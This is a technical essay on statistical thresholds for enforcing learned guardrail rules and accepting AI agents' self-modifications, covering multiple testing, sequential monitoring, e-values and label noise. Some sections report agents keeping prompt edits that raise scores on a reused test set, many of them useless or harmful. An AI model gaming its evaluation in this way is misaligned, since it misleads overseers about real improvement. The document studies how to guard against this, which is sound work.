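### A score that reaches 0.955 after two cases

*Compiled Memory* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes Atlas, a system that turns an agent's errors and successes into lessons and writes the best ones permanently into the agent's prompt. A language model first checks each lesson, which must also share at least two significant keywords with the episode it came from. Lessons that pass start with a confidence score of 0.5. Each corroboration closes 70% of the gap between the score and 1, and each contradiction multiplies the score by 0.7.

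One corroboration raises a lesson's score to 0.85, and two raise it to 0.955. Atlas considers a lesson for the prompt once its score reaches 0.85, so one corroboration is enough. If two corroborations count as two correct decisions out of two, the 5% lower bound on the lesson's accuracy, from a Beta posterior with a uniform prior, is 0.37, so a score of 0.955 does not show that the lesson is right about 95% of the time.

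The score also depends on the order of events. One corroboration and one contradiction give 0.595 if the contradiction comes last and 0.805 if it comes first. The score gives very little weight to a long history. After a hundred corroborations it is practically 1, but one contradiction lowers it to 0.7, below the cut-off, and one more corroboration raises it to 0.91.

If corroborations and contradictions alternate, the score settles at about 0.89 after each corroboration and about 0.62 after each contradiction. A lesson that is wrong half the time would therefore qualify for the prompt after each corroboration. The Wilson threshold with λ = 0.8 would reject it however long the record was. A weighting this steep discards nearly all the evidence in a long record, although recent events do deserve extra weight if the world has changed.

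Atlas still improved its agents. On a test of extracting clauses from contracts, the new prompt raised GPT-4o's score on a standard measure of overlap with the correct text from 61.9% to 70.5%. That result is weak evidence about the scoring itself, because it reflects the whole system, including the checks before scoring and the rewriting afterwards. In single runs of simpler versions, four lessons added 6.7 points and 20 lessons added only 1.0. Rhodes and Kang take this as evidence that a few clean lessons are better than many noisy ones, which is a reason for a stricter standard than one corroboration.

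### Are λ and *z* arbitrary?

The plain 80% threshold is the Wilson threshold with *z* = 0, which makes the required accuracy equal to λ at every record length. An operator who uses it has therefore also chosen a value of *z*, even though they set only one number explicitly. Over long records, they accept a risk of about 50% of enforcing a rule whose true accuracy is exactly λ. Minimum counts and hand-set scores also imply a risk, but usually nobody has calculated it.

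For a rule that refuses actions, the tolerated error 1 − λ is the largest share of wrong refusals that the operator will accept. Choosing it means weighing the harm of wrongly refusing an action against the harm of wrongly allowing one. An office manager can decide whether one wrong refusal in five is too many without knowing Wilson's formula. The value of *z* sets the tolerated risk that the rule's true share of wrong refusals exceeds this limit, which is 2.5% for 1.96 and 5% for 1.645.

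Other systems set explicit limits on error or risk. Nguyen and colleagues activate a rule only when a cautious estimate of its error is below a set maximum. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) sets a total risk for each change to an agent's memory and divides it among three tests: whether the change helps with its target task, whether it survives attempts to falsify it, and whether it damages what already worked.

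The share of enforced rules that are poor differs from the tolerated risk because it also depends on the mix of candidates. In the earlier example of 200 good candidates and 800 poor ones, about 145 of the good rules and three of the poor ones have perfect records after 16 cases each, so about 2% of the rules that pass are poor. If only 50 of the 1,000 candidates were good, it would be about 8%. Good rules that don't pass have made at least one mistake and have to wait for more cases.

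*Bootstrapping Self-Supervised Learning of Binary Classification Using Error Bounds* (2026) shows how the two settings interact in a robot insertion task. Its classifier treated a prediction as certain only if a Wilson bound reached a required level, λ. With α, the setting for tolerated risk, at 0.05, raising λ from 80% to 95% cut the average number of false positives from 39.6 to 6.5 and the number of certain predictions from 1,151 to 397. False positives fell from 3.4% to 1.6% of certain predictions. With α at 0.5, *z* is close to zero and very little confidence is required, and the same increase in λ did not reduce false positives at all.

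Setting λ too high can leave too few decisions covered by rules. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) derived rules from the logged behaviour of trained control networks, using a minimum count of eight and a cut-off on raw accuracy. Raising the cut-off to 0.90 left no decisions covered by any rule.

Wrong labels also limit how high λ can be set. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) shows that a raw cut-off above the share of correct labels excludes correct rules, and is more likely to do so the more cases they have. If 10% of labels are wrong and the cut-off is 95%, a rule that is always right passes 59% of the time after five cases, but only 6% of the time after 100. A lower bound stops most of the lucky passes on short records, but the correct rule will still fail on long ones because its observed accuracy will settle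 near 90%. The operator has to lower λ or improve the labels.

The choice of λ and *z* becomes arbitrary if somebody adjusts them after seeing which rules pass. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* guards against this by fixing every threshold on validation data before any test run. In the accounts department, a manager who wanted the spreadsheet rule enforced today could make it pass by lowering λ to 0.4, but would then have to state in writing that up to 60% of the rule's refusals may be wrong.

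## Many candidate rules and repeated checks

The Wilson threshold keeps the risk of accepting a bad rule near its stated level only if the operator chooses one rule in advance and checks it once. Learned guardrails seldom work that way. A language model can draft dozens of candidates in minutes, and a program can recalculate every candidate's record each time a new label arrives. Both practices give bad rules more chances to pass by luck.

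### The best of a hundred candidates

Suppose a system drafts 100 candidate rules, each with a true accuracy of 0.7. After five cases, about 17 will have a perfect record. After ten cases, about three will still have a perfect record, and there is a 94% chance that at least one will. An operator shown only those rules sees their perfect records but can't tell how many other candidates failed.

The correction extends the earlier calculation for one rule, which needs 59 clean cases to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%, because 0.95^*n* first falls below 0.05 at *n* = 59. With 100 candidates, the operator wants at most a 5% chance that any bad one passes. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so it is enough to allow each candidate a hundredth of the risk:

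0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05/100, so *n* ≥ ln(0.0005)/ln(0.95) = 148.2

Under the Bonferroni correction, each candidate therefore needs 149 clean cases. The correction holds even if many candidates are near-copies of one another, though it is then stricter than necessary. The number of cases needed rises slowly, by about 45 for every tenfold increase in candidates, from 104 for ten candidates to 194 for a thousand.

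The operator has to count every candidate that the system compared with the record, including those that nobody saw. If a program drafts 20 versions of a rule after each incident and forwards the one with the best record, five incidents produce 100 candidates, not five.

A milder standard controls the false-discovery rate, the expected share of bad rules among those accepted. The usual Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sets a risk threshold that depends on how many candidates pass. If 20 of the 100 pass, the threshold for each is 20 × 0.05/100 = 1% instead of 0.05%, which 90 clean cases are enough to meet. If only one passes, it still needs 149 clean cases.

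This standard suits a large set of rules where each mistake is a small nuisance. On average, up to one accepted rule in 20 may be bad, and the operator doesn't need to know beforehand what share of the candidates are good. But this average doesn't limit the chance that any particular rule is bad. If a rule can stop the payroll, the operator should hold it to the stricter standard.

### Cases that the rule was written to fit

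In the accounts department, the three spreadsheet reports cannot count as evidence for the spreadsheet rule, because the language model wrote the rule to fit them. Any rule written this way will match the reports it was based on.

A rule can fit all three known incidents by chance. Suppose each email has 20 yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with harm, such as whether it was sent before noon, and that yes and no are equally likely. Three incidents will all match on any one feature a quarter of the time, so on average they will share five of the 20, and each of the five suggests a rule that is right three times out of three. A language model can use far more than 20 features, and nobody can count the rules it implicitly passed over, so a Bonferroni correction cannot account for them. Evidence for the rule has to come entirely from cases that played no part in writing it.

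The operator can get such cases in two ways. One is to set aside some labelled cases at random before drafting begins. The operator can check rules against these held-out cases immediately, but a team with three reports has almost nothing to hold out. The held-out cases also come from the same weeks as the cases used for drafting. In the accounts department, neither half of a random split would contain an email to the auditors.

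The other way is to finalize the rule's wording and then collect new cases, for instance in observe-only mode. The model that drafted the rule cannot have seen these cases, and they can include kinds of work that had not yet occurred when it wrote the rule, but collecting them takes time. A deployment with a long history can get some of the advantages of both ways by splitting its log by date, drafting the rule from the older part and checking it against the newer part.

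If the team redrafts a failed rule after seeing which held-out cases it got wrong, the team cannot use those cases to validate the new wording, because they influenced that wording.

### A guard against one lucky result

*ScienceClaw* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that solves research tasks in 23 disciplines and turns successful repairs into reusable instructions and code. A proposed change must first fix the task it came from, starting from a clean state, and then improve results on independent validation tasks.

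Each discipline has only two sets of validation tasks, which the paper calls episodes, and the agent attempts each once. The guard accepts a change only if at least two episodes improve and at most one gets worse, so here both must improve. If it only required more episodes to improve than worsen, one lucky episode would be enough for a change to pass.

Zhang and colleagues work out the effect in a simple model. Let *a* be the probability that a change improves an episode and *b* the probability that it worsens one, and assume the two episodes are independent. Without the guard, a change passes if it improves both episodes, or improves one and leaves the other the same, which has probability *a*² + 2*a*(1 − *a* − *b*). With the guard, the probability is *a*².

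| Proposed change | *a* | *b* | Passes without guard | Passes with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Helpful | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The guard rejects three quarters of the helpful changes, but it makes an accepted change much more likely to be helpful. If the agent proposes ten useless changes for every helpful one, helpful changes make up 28% of those accepted without the guard and 71% with it. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how soon the agent will propose another helpful change.

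These probabilities are modelled, not measured. In the actual runs, ScienceClaw accepted 70 of 161 changes, and Zhang and colleagues report an erroneous promotion rate of 1.23%, compared with 3.80% to 7.25% for competing systems. The lower rate is weak evidence that the guard itself helps, because those systems differ in many other ways and the ablations remove other parts of the acceptance check but not this guard.

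The guard also doesn't correct for the number of attempts. Over seven rounds, each discipline produces seven proposals. If all seven were useless and their results independent, the chance of at least one passing would be 7% with the guard and 73% without it.

### One set of cases, many decisions

When a system repeatedly tests proposals on the same cases, its later proposals can also adapt to those cases. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured what happens when agents running on small Qwen models edit their own prompts and keep every change that raises their score on a small, reused set of questions. When no large improvement was available, the agents accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these were useless or harmful on fresh questions. The weakest agent's accuracy fell by 4.9 points.

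*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of such errors. First, picking the best of several proposals favours the luckiest. Second, each round of testing adds to the risk of an error. Third, when earlier results shape later proposals, those proposals depend on the test cases. An ordinary Bonferroni correction covers the first two causes but not the third, because it assumes that the proposals don't depend on the test cases.

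The REUSE method limits what the proposer can learn. After each round, the proposer is told only which proposal passed or that none did, and receives no scores or individual results from the test set. It can still adapt, but only to the sequence of past decisions, which has a limited number of possible values.

With *K* proposals per round, the number of possible histories containing *p* acceptances in the *t* − 1 rounds before round *t* is C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^*p*. For each imagined history, the next proposals are fixed without reference to the test cases, so an ordinary test of them is valid. Sun and colleagues then apply the Bonferroni idea to every proposal under every possible history. If α is the total risk, each comparison at round *t* after *p* acceptances gets

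δ = α × *w* × *v* / [C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p* + 1)]

where *w* = 1/[*t*(*t* + 1)] and *v* = 1/[(*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)]. These two weights divide the risk over an unlimited number of rounds and acceptances without exceeding the total.

With probability at least 1 − α, every change accepted during the whole run is a real improvement on the population from which the test cases came. The proof assumes that the test cases are independent draws from that population, that they were collected without influencing the system's development, and that the proposer learns about them only through the decisions.

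The standard for accepting a proposal rises steeply. The method compares the old and new versions on the cases where exactly one of them succeeds, and allots half of δ to this test. With eight proposals per round and α = 0.05, a first-round proposal that wins every such case needs 11 of them to be accepted. In round 100, after three acceptances, such a proposal needs 53.

Sun and colleagues prove that, for one class of threshold rules, the threshold must rise with the number of proposals and acceptances. If it rises too slowly, a proposer that sees only the decisions can make a false acceptance almost certain. The proof uses graded scores, so it does not establish the result for every pass-or-fail test.

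The same argument applies to a system that submits one candidate rule at a time, is told only whether it was accepted or rejected, and then drafts the next. Over ten rounds, the possible sequences of answers can lead to as many as 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different candidates. Each candidate that actually appears would need 194 cases without an error to show that its error rate is below 5%, compared with 104 if the ten candidates were fixed in advance. If the system also sees which held-out cases its rule got wrong, the number of possible candidates becomes so large that a count like this is of little use.

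Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on an agent that tuned a program for classifying forest cover. They ran each method 30 times for 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round, and used a separate set of 50,000 examples to check which accepted changes had actually helped. Taking the best-scoring proposal led to 75 false acceptances with a test set of 2,000 examples and still led to 71 with 10,000.

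REUSE made no false acceptances with either 2,000 or 10,000 examples. With 2,000, it improved accuracy by 7.02 percentage points, about as much as taking the best score (7.04). An ordinary Bonferroni rule also made no false acceptances, but it accepted only 1.3 changes per run and improved accuracy by 2.35 points. With 10,000 examples, the Bonferroni rule gained 6.90 points, so more data recovered most of the accuracy lost to the strict correction.

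The comparison between REUSE and the Bonferroni rule doesn't isolate the effect of their thresholds. REUSE's threshold is stricter for most of a run, so it cannot explain the larger gain. A likelier explanation is that only REUSE's proposer worked on drafts with separate development data before submitting changes for a decision. In practice, it is useful to improve a rule on one set of cases and save another for the decision. Also, even if the acceptances were independent, a record of no errors in about 96 of them is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%.

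### Checking after every case

A single rule can also get many chances to pass a gate that checks it repeatedly. In LiSA, Kim and colleagues use a type of gate that enforces a rule once the 5% lower bound from a Beta posterior reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.55, a rule needs five supports to pass with no contradictions, seven with one contradiction, and nine with two.

A coin-flip rule is right half the time. It passes at case 5 if all five decisions are correct, which has probability 1/32, or 3.1%. If it makes one mistake in those five cases, it can still pass at case 8 by getting the next three right. There are five places for the mistake, so this adds 5/256, or 2.0%. To pass for the first time at case 11, it must make its first mistake by case 5 and its second by case 8. There are 25 ways to do this, which adds 25/2,048, or 1.2%.

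| Cases so far | Record that passes | Chance of passing here for the first time | Total chance so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 to 0 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 7 to 1 | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 9 to 2 | 1.2% | 6.3% |

The total has doubled by case 11, although no single check looks lenient. The Wilson threshold with λ = 0.8 and *z* = 1.96 has the same problem. A rule with a true accuracy of exactly 0.8 has a 2.8% chance of passing at 16 cases. If a program checks after every case and enforces the rule as soon as it passes, the chance of passing rises to 4.3% by case 25 and 7.0% by case 47.

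*Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) points out that a continuously monitored random process will eventually cross any constant threshold of this kind, however high, even if there is no real effect. So a rule whose accuracy is exactly at the limit will pass at some point if the program keeps checking it with the same *z*.

Statisticians have warned since the 1940s against checking results repeatedly and stopping once they are significant. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) recounts that William Feller noticed this practice in research on extrasensory perception, and that Frank Anscombe called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". It also cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after looking at whether their results were significant.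 According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, ten uncorrected looks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and testing at 1.07% on each look brings the total back to 5%.

### Why clinical trials are strict early on

Clinical trials face this problem because an independent board often reviews the results while patients are still joining. If a treatment clearly works, the board may recommend stopping early. Two standard designs fix the number of looks in advance and set a critical value for each, which plays the part of *z*. The Pocock design uses the same value every time, while the O'Brien–Fleming design starts very high and comes down. Lan and DeMets list both for five equally spaced looks and a total one-sided error of 2.5%:

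| Look | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien–Fleming | 4.56 | 3.23 | 2.63 | 2.28 | 2.04 |
| Pocock | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 |

If a treatment has no effect, its test statistic exceeds 4.56 at the first look in about one in 400,000 trials, and 2.04 at the last look in about one in 48. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the formula for the critical values in the first row as a constant divided by the square root of the information collected so far. Here the constant is 2.04, and the information is the fraction of the data collected.

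Suppose an operator plans to collect 100 cases, check the rule after every 20, and enforce it if its accuracy is above λ = 0.8. With the O'Brien–Fleming values, the Wilson formula gives a threshold of 0.8*n* + 8.16 correct decisions after *n* cases. At every check, the rule must therefore have about eight more correct decisions than a rule with exactly 80% accuracy would average. A good rule can easily build that lead over 100 cases, but no rule can do so in 20, because even a perfect record would be only four ahead.

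| Cases | *z* = 1.96 at every check | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | impossible | impossible |
| 40 | 37 | 39 | impossible |
| 60 | 55 | 56 | 57 |
| 80 | 72 | 73 | 73 |
| 100 | 88 | 90 | 89 |

The O'Brien–Fleming correction mainly delays excellent rules. A rule with a true accuracy of 0.98 has a 67% chance of passing at 20 cases if the operator doesn't correct for repeated checks. With the correction, it cannot pass before case 60, when its chance is 97%. The correction has little effect on a rule that needs all 100 cases, because the rule must make 89 correct decisions instead of 88.

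The O'Brien–Fleming method is the clearest precedent for being stricter with rules that have few observations. It requires more confidence, not just a higher score, when the record is short. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, show why with a simulated trial of a treatment that does nothing. When each group has 143 patients, 45 have recovered in one and 29 in the other, and the difference looks statistically significant. By the end of the trial the gap is still 16 patients, but the groups are much larger, so the difference in recovery rates is small and no longer significant.

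Repeated checks can keep the total error within its limit without being stricter early on, and Pocock's constant critical value does this as well as O'Brien–Fleming. The designer chooses how to divide the allowed error among the checks. O'Brien–Fleming reserves nearly all of it for the end, which keeps the final test close to an ordinary one and usually requires a smaller study than Pocock's plan. In *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials*, a reanalysis of a myeloma trial, an O'Brien–Fleming type of plan needed 702 patients and a Pocock type 838. In *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding one early look with O'Brien–Fleming limits raised the maximum sample from 500 to between 502 and 519, depending on the purpose of the early look.

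The argument for saving the error budget for later checks seems stronger for learned rules than for trials. A trial randomises its patients, so the early ones resemble the later ones, but a guardrail's first cases are often complaints from a few weeks of work and are less representative than later cases.

But strict early limits can delay stopping a trial when the treatment works. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing clots after a stroke, which used fairly even limits across its looks. It stopped after a quarter of the planned patients had completed follow-up, with *p* = 0.004 against a limit of 0.0125. With four looks, an O'Brien–Fleming limit at that point would have been about 0.00003, so the trial would have continued and more patients would have gone without the procedure.

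### Spending the error budget on a flexible schedule

Both designs require the analyst to set the number of looks in advance, but Lan and DeMets removed this requirement. Their method starts with a function for how much of the total error the study may have used by each point, rising from zero at the start to the full amount at the end. At each look, the analyst calculates how much the function has risen since the last look and sets the critical value so that the chance of a first false success at this look equals that increase. The critical value depends on the current and past looks, not on future ones.

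Some spending functions closely match the older designs. One gives critical values of 4.90, 3.35, 2.68, 2.29 and 2.03 for five equally spaced looks, close to O'Brien–Fleming. Another uses 62% of the error budget by the halfway point and gives values close to Pocock's. A third uses the budget at an even rate. Lan and DeMets stress that the function must be chosen before anyone monitors the data.

They also found the first function very conservative at the start and suggest capping its values at 3.5, which makes the first look much less strict with little effect on later looks. For a total error of 5%, the cap lowers the first value from 4.23 to 3.50, raises the second from 2.89 to 2.91, and leaves the others unchanged.

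Error spending suits an operator who reviews rules when time allows, perhaps at 18 cases, then 45, then 70. But the operator must still fix the study's total number of cases in advance. If the rule hasn't passed by the time the study reaches that total, no error budget remains for testing it on the cases the guardrail continues to log.

### Bounds that hold at every moment

Newer methods don't require a planned stopping point. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) construct a confidence sequence, which has one interval for every sample size. With 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true value. The 95% guarantee of an ordinary interval holds only for one sample size chosen beforehand. With a confidence sequence, an operator can check the results after every case and stop for any reason.

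Allowing for repeated checks makes the interval wider, though Howard and colleagues show that its width can stay below twice that of an ordinary large-sample interval over a very wide range of sample sizes. The choice of formula matters a lot for short records. Their simplest formula, applied to right-or-wrong decisions, needs 100 clean cases before its lower bound reaches 0.80. They recommend it only where a simple formula is essential.

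A more efficient method measures the evidence with an imaginary bet. The bettor starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the rule is bad, at odds that would be fair if the rule were exactly at the limit. The bettor's current wealth is called an e-value. If the rule is bad, the bettor cannot expect to make money, and the chance that the e-value ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. Reaching 40 at any point is therefore strong evidence that the rule is good. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, calls the theory of e-values the most technically novel development of the period.

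For a limit of 0.8, one suitable bet multiplies the money by 0.95/0.8 = 1.1875 after each correct decision and by 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 after each wrong one. If the rule's true accuracy is 0.8, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.1875 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 1, so the bet is fair. The table compares the number of cases a rule needs to pass using this bet with the number it needs under the earlier Wilson threshold.

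| Contradictions | Wilson, one check | Betting, a check after every case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 22 |
| 1 | 25 | 31 |
| 2 | 33 | 40 |

Being able to check at any time requires six or seven extra cases for excellent rules, and more if the bet is poorly suited to the rule. With these multipliers, a rule with a true accuracy of 0.9 would typically need around 230 cases. Multipliers of 1.125 and 0.5 would reduce that to about 100, but a flawless rule would then need 32 cases instead of 22. Ramdas and colleagues describe spreading the money over several bets when the true accuracy is unknown.

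ZayxShawn uses such a bet to decide whether an agent should keep a change to its prompt. The test runs the old and new versions on the same questions and ignores questions where both succeed or both fail. Each remaining question multiplies the wealth by 1.5 if the new version wins and by 0.5 if it loses, and the agent keeps the change once the wealth reaches 20. That takes eight wins without a loss, or ten wins with one. A guardrail test would likewise count only the actions where a new rule and the base guardrail disagree, since only those show whether the rule would help.

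In a controlled experiment, ZayxShawn hid one large improvement among many useless changes. The usual practice of keeping any change that scored higher accepted three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them were false. The betting test accepted only the real improvement and needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early. A paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well as the betting test when the improvement was large. When the improvement was smaller, the betting test gained 14 points and the usual practice gained 18.

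The 5% limit in this test applies to each change separately, so 100 useless changes could still produce about five false acceptances. ZayxShawn tried correcting for the false-discovery rate over the whole run but dropped the correction because it sometimes rejected the one real improvement.

A guardrail that drafts many candidate rules and checks each one continuously needs to correct for both the number of candidates and the repeated checks. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that VEPA lacks these corrections. With 100 candidates, a limit of 0.8 and a total risk of 2.5%, the required wealth rises from 40 to 4,000, and reaching it takes 49 clean cases under the first bet. A false-discovery correction for e-values, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) credits to Wang and Ramdas, would require 31 if 20 of the candidates passed. At the accounts department's rate of 200 outside spreadsheet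 requests a year, 49 cases would take about three months and 31 about two.

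## Wrong, linked and missing feedback

Strict thresholds protect against luck, but they rely on correct labels, independent cases and a record that resembles future work. Feedback from a real office often meets none of these conditions. More cases can make up for some of the damage, but sometimes extra cases of the same kind only make a wrong answer look more certain.

### Wrong labels

Suppose that whoever labels the cases gets each one wrong with probability ρ, regardless of the case. A label supports a rule when the rule and the label are both right or both wrong. For a rule with true accuracy θ, the expected observed accuracy is:

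θ(1 − ρ) + (1 − θ)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)θ

*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) uses the same formula and cites work from as early as 1988 on this kind of random flipping. The factor 1 − 2ρ shrinks the difference between any two rules. The table applies the formula to an excellent rule (θ = 0.98) and a poor one (θ = 0.7). The last column shows roughly how many cases an excellent rule needs, on average, before its record is 20 times as likely to come from an excellent rule as from a poor one.

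| Labels flipped | Excellent rule appears as | Poor rule appears as | Supports that cancel one contradiction | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 8.0 | 11 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.66 | 3.7 | 22 |
| 20% | 0.79 | 0.62 | 2.4 | 46 |

Flipped labels mainly weaken the evidence from contradictions, because when a fifth of the labels are wrong, a contradiction may well come from one of them.

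More cases don't help if wrong labels keep even a perfect rule from meeting the error threshold. Nguyen and colleagues enforce a rule while the median estimate of its error is below 5%, and a new rule needs 13 cases without a recorded error to qualify. If 10% of labels are flipped, a perfect rule has a 25% chance of starting with 13 such cases. As flipped labels accumulated, though, its estimated error would rise toward 10% and it would no longer be enforced.

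An operator who knows ρ can adjust the limit. With ρ = 0.1, a rule with a true accuracy of 0.8 has an expected observed accuracy of 0.74, so the lower bound needs to reach only 0.74. But overestimating ρ lets worse rules through. If the operator assumes ρ = 0.2 when it is actually 0.1, the limit falls to 0.68, which corresponds to a true accuracy of 0.725.

Two people can label the same cases separately to estimate ρ. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other, they will disagree on 18% of cases. They won't disagree about cases where both misunderstand the policy in the same way.

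Such shared misunderstandings can do more harm than random slips. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* distinguishes random label noise, which raises a model's measured error without necessarily making the model worse, from label bias, such as systematic overdiagnosis. Suppose an employee in the accounts department believes that no spreadsheet should leave the company, and labels 90 of the year's 150 legitimate requests "should have refused". The spreadsheet rule would then have 140 supports in 200 cases, an observed accuracy of 70%, although its true accuracy is 25%. Another year of labels from the same employee would not correct the error. Both Nguyen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues tested their guardrails with randomly flipped labels, which are easier to average out than biased ones.

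### Linked cases

Suppose a rule has 20 supporting reports and no contradicting ones, but all 20 come from four long sessions. If a supplier asked for the same file five times in one session, the fifth report adds little evidence beyond the first.

The usual correction divides the number of cases by a design effect:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *m* is the number of cases per session and *r* is the correlation between cases in the same session, which is 0 when they are no more alike than cases from different sessions and 1 when they are copies. With *n* = 20, *m* = 5 and *r* = 0.5, the effective sample size is 20/3, or about 7, so the exact 95% lower bound on the rule's accuracy falls from 0.86 to about 0.64.

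Collecting more reports from the same four sessions would barely help, because any number of them would carry no more information than 4/0.5 = 8 independent cases. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for judgments from a single cluster, which at *r* = 0.5 carry no more information than two independent judgments.

Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation* gives the example of a medical trial with 50 referrals per practice and a correlation of only 0.019. The design effect is 1.93, so the trial needs almost twice as many patients. If an agent repeats a scheduled task 50 times, the correlation between runs could be much higher.

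It is hard to estimate *r*. A perfect record provides no information about it, because there are no errors that could cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for AI tests with related questions. These are calculated from the differences between each score and the average, so they are zero after a perfect record, as is the width of the Wald interval. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

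A guardrail operator with four sessions can more simply count each session once, as Liao and colleagues do with episodes. This treats *r* as 1 and gives four clean cases, with a lower bound of 0.47. It discards some information but avoids guessing *r*. It also doesn't account for links between sessions, such as 20 sessions all from the week before a tax deadline.

### Successes that nobody reports

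The spreadsheet rule's record would be misleading even if staff reported a few successful deliveries as well as leaks. Suppose they report 40% of the 50 leaks and 1% of the 150 legitimate deliveries over a year. On average, the rule would have 20 supports and 1.5 contradictions, for an observed accuracy of 93%. More years of reports would make that figure more precise but no closer to the true 25%.

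People are also more likely to report some errors than others. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* gives a medical example, in which finances and the severity of symptoms affect whether someone with a disease sees a doctor. In an office, a leaked payroll file probably leads to a report, while a price list sent to the wrong supplier may not. A rule's record then reflects how it handles alarming cases, even if most of the actions it covers are mundane.

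### Blocked actions have no outcome

Enforcing a rule creates another gap in the record. If the guardrail blocks an agent from sending a spreadsheet, nobody finds out what would have happened if the agent had sent it. Evidence that the rule is wrong becomes rare because the rule prevents the actions that would produce it.

This is the selective labels problem, a term from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains it with loans. A lender learns whether approved applicants repay, but has no repayment data for applicants it turned down. It can use old records to check a stricter policy, because they include the outcomes of loans that the new policy would refuse, but it can't check a more lenient policy this way.

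Learned rules have the same asymmetry. An operator can test a candidate rule that refuses actions by running it in observe-only mode and seeing what happens when the actions it would have blocked go through. A candidate rule that allows actions the base guardrail now blocks can't be tested this way, because the blocked actions never run. Suppose 40 of the 100 actions in its scope went through, 38 of them harmlessly, and the base guardrail blocked the other 60. The rule's accuracy on all 100 could be anywhere between 38% and 98%.

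Once a rule is enforced, only the actions it allows produce outcomes to learn from. Computer scientists call learning with feedback only on accepted items apple tasting, after a 1992 paper by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. A sorter who throws away an apple never learns whether it was good. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) points out that mistakes on rejected items still count against the learner, even though it doesn't observe them.

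People can complain when the guardrail refuses their requests. If they don't, how strongly their silence suggests that the refusals were right depends on how likely they would have been to complain had the refusals been wrong. Kaur (2026) similarly argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a safety test that finds no harm is informative only to the extent that it would find harm more often in an unsafe system than in a safe one.

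Suppose that 5% of wrongly refused people complain. The spreadsheet rule, which is wrong 75% of the time, would have a 47% chance of making 20 refusals without a complaint. A rule that is wrong 2% of the time would have a 98% chance, so that outcome is only 2.1 times as likely from the better rule. A single refusal that was reviewed and found to be correct would be 3.9 times as likely from the better rule, which makes it stronger evidence than the 20 refusals without a complaint. A program that counted those 20 refusals as supports would calculate a lower bound of 0.86.

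### Reviewing what the guardrail refused

The standard remedy is to check some rejected items anyway. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses an algorithm by Helmbold and colleagues that randomly checks items the learner would have rejected. Randomness isn't necessary in theory, since *Deterministic Apple Tasting* presents a learner that works without it. For a guardrail, however, random selection lets the operator estimate the error rate for all refusals from the checked ones.

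Letting randomly chosen blocked actions through would be reckless if one of them might involve the payroll file. It is safer to have a person review the blocked request and judge whether it was legitimate, but the resulting label is an opinion about an action that didn't happen. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies this problem in neurological patients whose treatment decisions left their potential for recovery unknown. It uses experts' estimates of the missing outcomes and evaluates those cases separately from the ones with observed outcomes. A guardrail's log could likewise keep reviewers' judgments separate from known outcomes.

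The amount of review needed depends on how often the rule is wrong. Someone who reviewed every refusal by the spreadsheet rule would have a 98% chance of finding a mistake among the first three. If they reviewed a random tenth, the rule would have to make 39 refusals before they had a 95% chance of finding one, which would take about ten weeks at 200 refusals a year. For a rule that is wrong only 5% of the time, reviewing a tenth would take almost 600 refusals to reach the same chance. It makes sense to review every refusal while a rule is new and reduce the share later.

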